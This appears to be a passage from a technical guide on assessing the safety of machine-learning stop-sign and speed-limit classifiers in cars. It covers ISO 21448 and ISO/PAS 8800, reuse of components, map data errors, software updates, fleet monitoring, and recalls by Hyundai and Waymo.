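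ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. It would cover a stop-sign classifier in a car that drives itself, but not the same classifier in a function that brakes for stop signs while a driver supervises.

### Arguments that an assessor should reject

A developer can complete every document that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for and still have a car that too often brakes when it shouldn't, so following the process doesn't show that the error rate is acceptable. The developer still has to measure the error rate. Records of the process can make that measurement more credible by showing that nobody trained on the test images or changed the pass mark afterwards.

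An assessor can test for this by asking what result would have made the developer withdraw the claim. For the braking function, a good answer would be more than the permitted number of false activations in a test drive of fixed length. If the developer can't name one, the assessor should reject the claim.

The assessor should also reject a limit that the developer copied from another project. Nobody can tell whether a miss rate of 7% is acceptable for a new function until they have worked out how often those misses would lead to a collision.

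Some arguments contain a correct calculation but rest on an unsupported assumption. In the design that combines the classifier with a map, the car brakes falsely once per 210,000 km if the classifier's false reports fall evenly along the road, which means it reports a stop sign at about one outdated map entry in 200. But map entries often become outdated because a road authority has replaced a stop sign with a different sign, which the classifier might mistake for the original. If it does so at one outdated entry in 20, the car brakes falsely every 20,000 km, 25 times as often as the limit allows.

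The assessor should therefore ask for test results at outdated entries as well as an average over all roads. If there is one outdated entry per 1,000 km, the limit of one false activation per 500,000 km allows an error at one outdated entry in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier meets this limit, the developer needs to test it at about 1,500 outdated entries without it reporting a stop sign at any of them.

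## Moving an accepted component to another use

An assessor who accepts a safety case accepts the component for one stated use. If a road authority has accepted the sign classifier for its inventory, a car maker can reuse the program but not the conclusion that its errors are tolerable. That conclusion depended on who reads the inventory, the consequences of a wrong entry and what the survey photographs look like, all of which are different in a car.

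According to ISO 21448, the definition of a validation target depends on the target markets and operational scenarios, so a target defined for one market may be wrong for another. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF Terminology Mapping and Methodological Extension*, a paper on hazard analysis, adds that developers need detailed knowledge of a system's operational context to identify its functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Developers therefore can't finish identifying these for a classifier until they know how it will be used.

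### From a survey photograph to a braking car

A classifier's errors can affect a car that doesn't contain the classifier. Suppose a survey vehicle photographs a faded 80 km/h sign, and the classifier reads it as 30. The error enters the authority's inventory. A map company imports the inventory and gives that stretch of road a limit of 30. A car whose speed assistance relies on the map then slows from 80 to 30 km/h on an open road, with a lorry behind it.

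| Step | Evidence that probably exists | Evidence that is missing | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier fills the inventory | An audit of the share of wrong entries | How many speed limits are too low or too high, and how old each entry is | The road authority, if it offers the data for use in vehicles |
| The inventory fills the map | A check that the import was complete | Whether each limit is on the right road, in the right direction and over the right distance | The map company |
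| The map supplies the car | Tests with correct limits | What the car does when the map is wrong or disagrees with the camera | The car maker |
| The car slows | The driver can press the accelerator | How often drivers do so in time, and whether the braking endangers anyone behind | The car maker |

The second step can create an error even when the classifier is right. An inventory records where a sign stands, while a map must show which road the limit applies to and where it ends. The classifier could read a 30 sign on an exit correctly, and the limit could still be assigned to the motorway beside it. An audit that compares inventory entries with photographs would not reveal this error, because the inventory entry is correct.

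The number of people affected also changes. In the earlier example, 1,500 of the inventory's 100,000 entries are still wrong after review. Suppose 300 of these are speed limit signs recorded with the wrong number. At €20 each, they cost the authority €6,000. If 1,000 cars that use the map pass each of those signs daily, the cars receive 300,000 wrong limits a day.

Some speed limits in the inventory are wrong for reasons other than perception errors. Kuhn (2023), in *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving*, lists other reasons why a map may differ from the road, including processing errors, interrupted updates and changes to the road. Suppose the inventory contains 30,000 speed limits, 2% of them change each year, and the authority surveys every road once a year. About 300 entries are then out of date at any time, as many as the classifier got wrong, so a perfect classifier would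 remove only half of the wrong limits.

### What the standards say about outside information

ISO 21448 includes maps and information from road infrastructure in the evaluation of functional insufficiencies if they can affect the safety of the intended functionality. It also covers communication with a back office that can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to hazards. A car maker therefore can't leave the map out of its analysis just because another company produced it.

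ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety directly, for example by detecting objects, or indirectly, for example through field monitoring. It doesn't cover the development of those elements, although their developers can use it as a reference where their own field has no guidance. The inventory classifier's effect on the car is therefore the car maker's concern, but the document doesn't cover how the road authority trains the classifier.

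When several companies develop a product together, they can settle this in a contract. According to LHP Engineering Solutions' *The Guide to SOTIF ISO 21448* (2024), an engineering firm's summary of the standard, they must define, early in the project, a development interface agreement that assigns the safety activities and ensures they exchange enough technical information. But a road authority that publishes its inventory as open data may not know that a map company uses it. Without an agreement, the car maker or the map company has to check the limits on the road. To show with 95% confidence that at most one limit in 1,000 is too low, it would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen limits and find none that is too low.

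In *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification*, Italiano, Marino and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct way to pass road operators' records to cars. They score how well each 100 m of motorway supports automated driving by rating features such as markings, maintenance and detailed maps from 0 to 2, using inspection records, other documents and checks on site. The score is the weighted sum of the ratings, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, with weights from a survey of 17 experts. If it reaches 66%, a roadside unit can recommend the corresponding automation levels to passing vehicles.

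Such a score can hide a serious gap. If each of the four groups of features counts once, with its average weight for levels 3 and 4, a stretch rated 0 for markings and signs but given full marks for everything else scores 78%, and the system would recommend automated driving there. Italiano and colleagues applied the method to a 24 km motorway section in Italy but didn't test how vehicles performed on it. They chose the 66% threshold because it marks the top third of the scale, and say that future studies could calibrate it with performance data. Until then, the score seems useful for planning maintenance, which is much closer to the original purpose of the records.

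### Components developed out of context

Suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 allows this by treating the component as a "safety element out of context". Intertek's *Exploring safety elements out of context* (2026) explains that the supplier replaces the missing information about the vehicle with justified assumptions and derives the safety requirements from them. ISO 21448 has a similar concept. According to LHP Engineering Solutions, the supplier must document the assumptions, which are then checked for validity during safety activities for the complete vehicle functions.

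The company that puts the component into a vehicle, the integrator, has to check every assumption. Suppose a classifier needs a stop sign to be at least 40 pixels wide, and the supplier assumes that it will be at 40 m. The integrator's camera has half as many pixels per degree, so the sign reaches 40 pixels only at 20 m. Stopping from 50 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 19 m, which leaves less than a metre to confirm the sign. The car therefore can't stop comfortably, even though the classifier works as the supplier promised.

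An inventory classifier doesn't qualify as such an element, even if it works well, because nobody wrote down assumptions about a vehicle. Before reusing it, a developer can compare the old and new uses point by point.

| Point to compare | Inventory | Braking function | Evidence needed for the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer of the output | Staff | Software | A new error limit, derived from possible harm |
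| Authority | Staff can order an inspection | The software can brake at full force | A hazard analysis with the new authority |
| Conditions | Daylight in good weather | Any weather in which the function is on | Separate tests for night, rain and snow |
| Sensor | A survey camera | A camera behind the windscreen | Recordings from that camera in its final position |
| Classes | Every sign along the road | Signs that apply to this car | New labels, and tests with signs for other roads or on lorries |
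| Time to correct | Weeks | Less than a second | A limit on runs of errors, not just on single images |

The effect of how a sensor is installed is easy to underestimate. ISO 21448 lists the optical properties of the windscreen as a factor that can affect a camera, and notes that a poorly placed sensor can produce noisy output because of vibration. Testing the same camera model on a tripod does not cover either effect.

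Developers should make the same comparison even when the new use seems less dangerous. Confusing 30 and 80 speed-limit signs doesn't affect a function that brakes only for stop signs, but it is a serious error in a speed-limit display.

### Retraining and software updates

Updating a component also reopens its acceptance, even if its use stays the same. LHP Engineering Solutions says that software updates must be verified and validated as rigorously as the original release, but concedes that the industry has not yet worked out how to do this for complex systems.

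A recall of Volvo cars illustrates the danger, although it did not involve perception or, as far as is known, machine learning. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) traced a braking defect to an over-the-air update meant to fix the rear-view camera. After the update, plug-in hybrid and electric cars in certain driving modes could lose their brakes if they coasted downhill for at least 100 seconds, a defect that testing the camera alone would not have revealed.

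How much a developer has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A retrained network with the same camera | An image-by-image comparison with the old version, the error limits for each condition, the calibration of confidence scores, the uncertainty threshold, and the test for false braking |
| A new camera or mounting position | All of the above, with new recordings |
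| A new class of sign | The hazard analysis for that class, then all tests of the retrained network |
| A new source of map data | A sample of limits on the road, tests at outdated entries, and tests in which map and camera disagree |
| A new threshold for braking | The limits for both false and missed braking, in recordings and on a test track |

The test for false braking is the hardest to repeat. In the earlier example, 30 test cars need a year to cover 1.5 million km. A developer who retrains the classifier every three months would need 120 cars to cover the same distance between versions, and each test would still end just as the next version arrived. Unless replayed recordings can replace much of the driving, the developer may have to release fewer updates.

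*GB/T 43267-2023* (Standardization Administration of China, 2023), China's version of ISO 21448, adds a section on over-the-air updates to one of its annexes. A future international edition could usefully include one too.

### Monitoring after release

ISO added clause 13, on the operation phase, in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. According to LHP Engineering Solutions' summary, the developer has to define a monitoring process before release and carry it out for as long as the function is in operation. The developer may have to reconsider the risk if the fleet reveals a new hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition, or if an assumption stops being true, for example because traffic rules change.

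A large fleet can measure an error rate much faster than test cars can. If 100,000 cars each drive 12,500 km a year, they cover about 3.4 million km a day. If the error rate is at the limit of one false activation per 500,000 km, the developer should see about seven a day. If an update doubles the rate, the developer will probably be able to tell from a week's data, which would include about 96 false activations instead of 48. But during that week, the drivers and the people in cars behind them bear the risk. Sending the update to 1,000 cars first exposes fewer people, but those cars need about 15 days to cover 500,000 km, so a moderate increase could go unnoticed for months.

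Missed signs are harder to monitor because the car does nothing to trigger a report. The developer can instead look for places where the map has a stop sign and drivers brake, but the classifier detects no sign. Repeated overrides can indicate a wrong speed limit. If 20 of 25 drivers press the accelerator where the car slows to 30, someone should check the sign. The car maker then has to tell the map company, which has to tell the road authority. Otherwise the next import may restore the same error.

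### Early braking in Hyundai cars

In May 2026, Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles in the United States, mostly Tucsons, because they could brake suddenly and earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), attributes the braking to front-camera software that could make the collision-avoidance system too sensitive to objects ahead. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, another vehicle had hit the braking car from behind, allegedly causing four injuries.

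Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner's complaint, and reproduced the problem that June. It tested new software in February 2026 and proposed a service campaign in March. After feedback from the regulator, it decided on May 11 to conduct a recall. The new software changes when the system activates and at what distance from the vehicle ahead.

The report doesn't say whether the software is learned. It describes the logic as "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes, so the car may have detected the vehicle ahead correctly but reacted too early. The case is therefore good evidence that camera software can cause unwanted braking and rear-end collisions, but weak evidence about classifiers.

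The reports are also not enough to calculate the rate of early braking. If each vehicle had covered a hypothetical 10,000 km, there would be one report per 11 million km. The component would then meet the example's limit of one false activation per 500,000 km only if drivers reported at least one in every 22 activations. Many drivers probably don't report a brief jolt.

Hyundai also doesn't publish test results for the new software. Later activation should reduce unwanted braking, but it could leave less time to avoid a real collision. An assessor would need results for both unwanted braking and late braking before accepting the update.

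### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

A second case concerns whether a software fix by the robotaxi company Waymo worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarises NHTSA's filing. Waymo vehicles had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or a stop arm out. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall that December. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix.

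This doesn't prove that the fix made no difference. If there were 20 incidents in 5 million km before the fix and 30 in 30 million km after it, most would have come after the fix even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. Bot Mutiny says the total count is hidden, so outsiders can't make this comparison. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Continued incidents still mean the fix did not fully solve the problem, and a lower rate could still be unacceptable where children cross the road.

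The cause of the later incidents is also unresolved. The vehicles may have failed to recognise the stop arm, or recognised it and made the wrong decision. Another Waymo recall shows how this distinction affects which fix would work. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that 3,791 vehicles could detect standing water on a fast road and slow down without stopping. Waymo first responded by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps. Retraining the detector would not have helped if it had already recognised the water.
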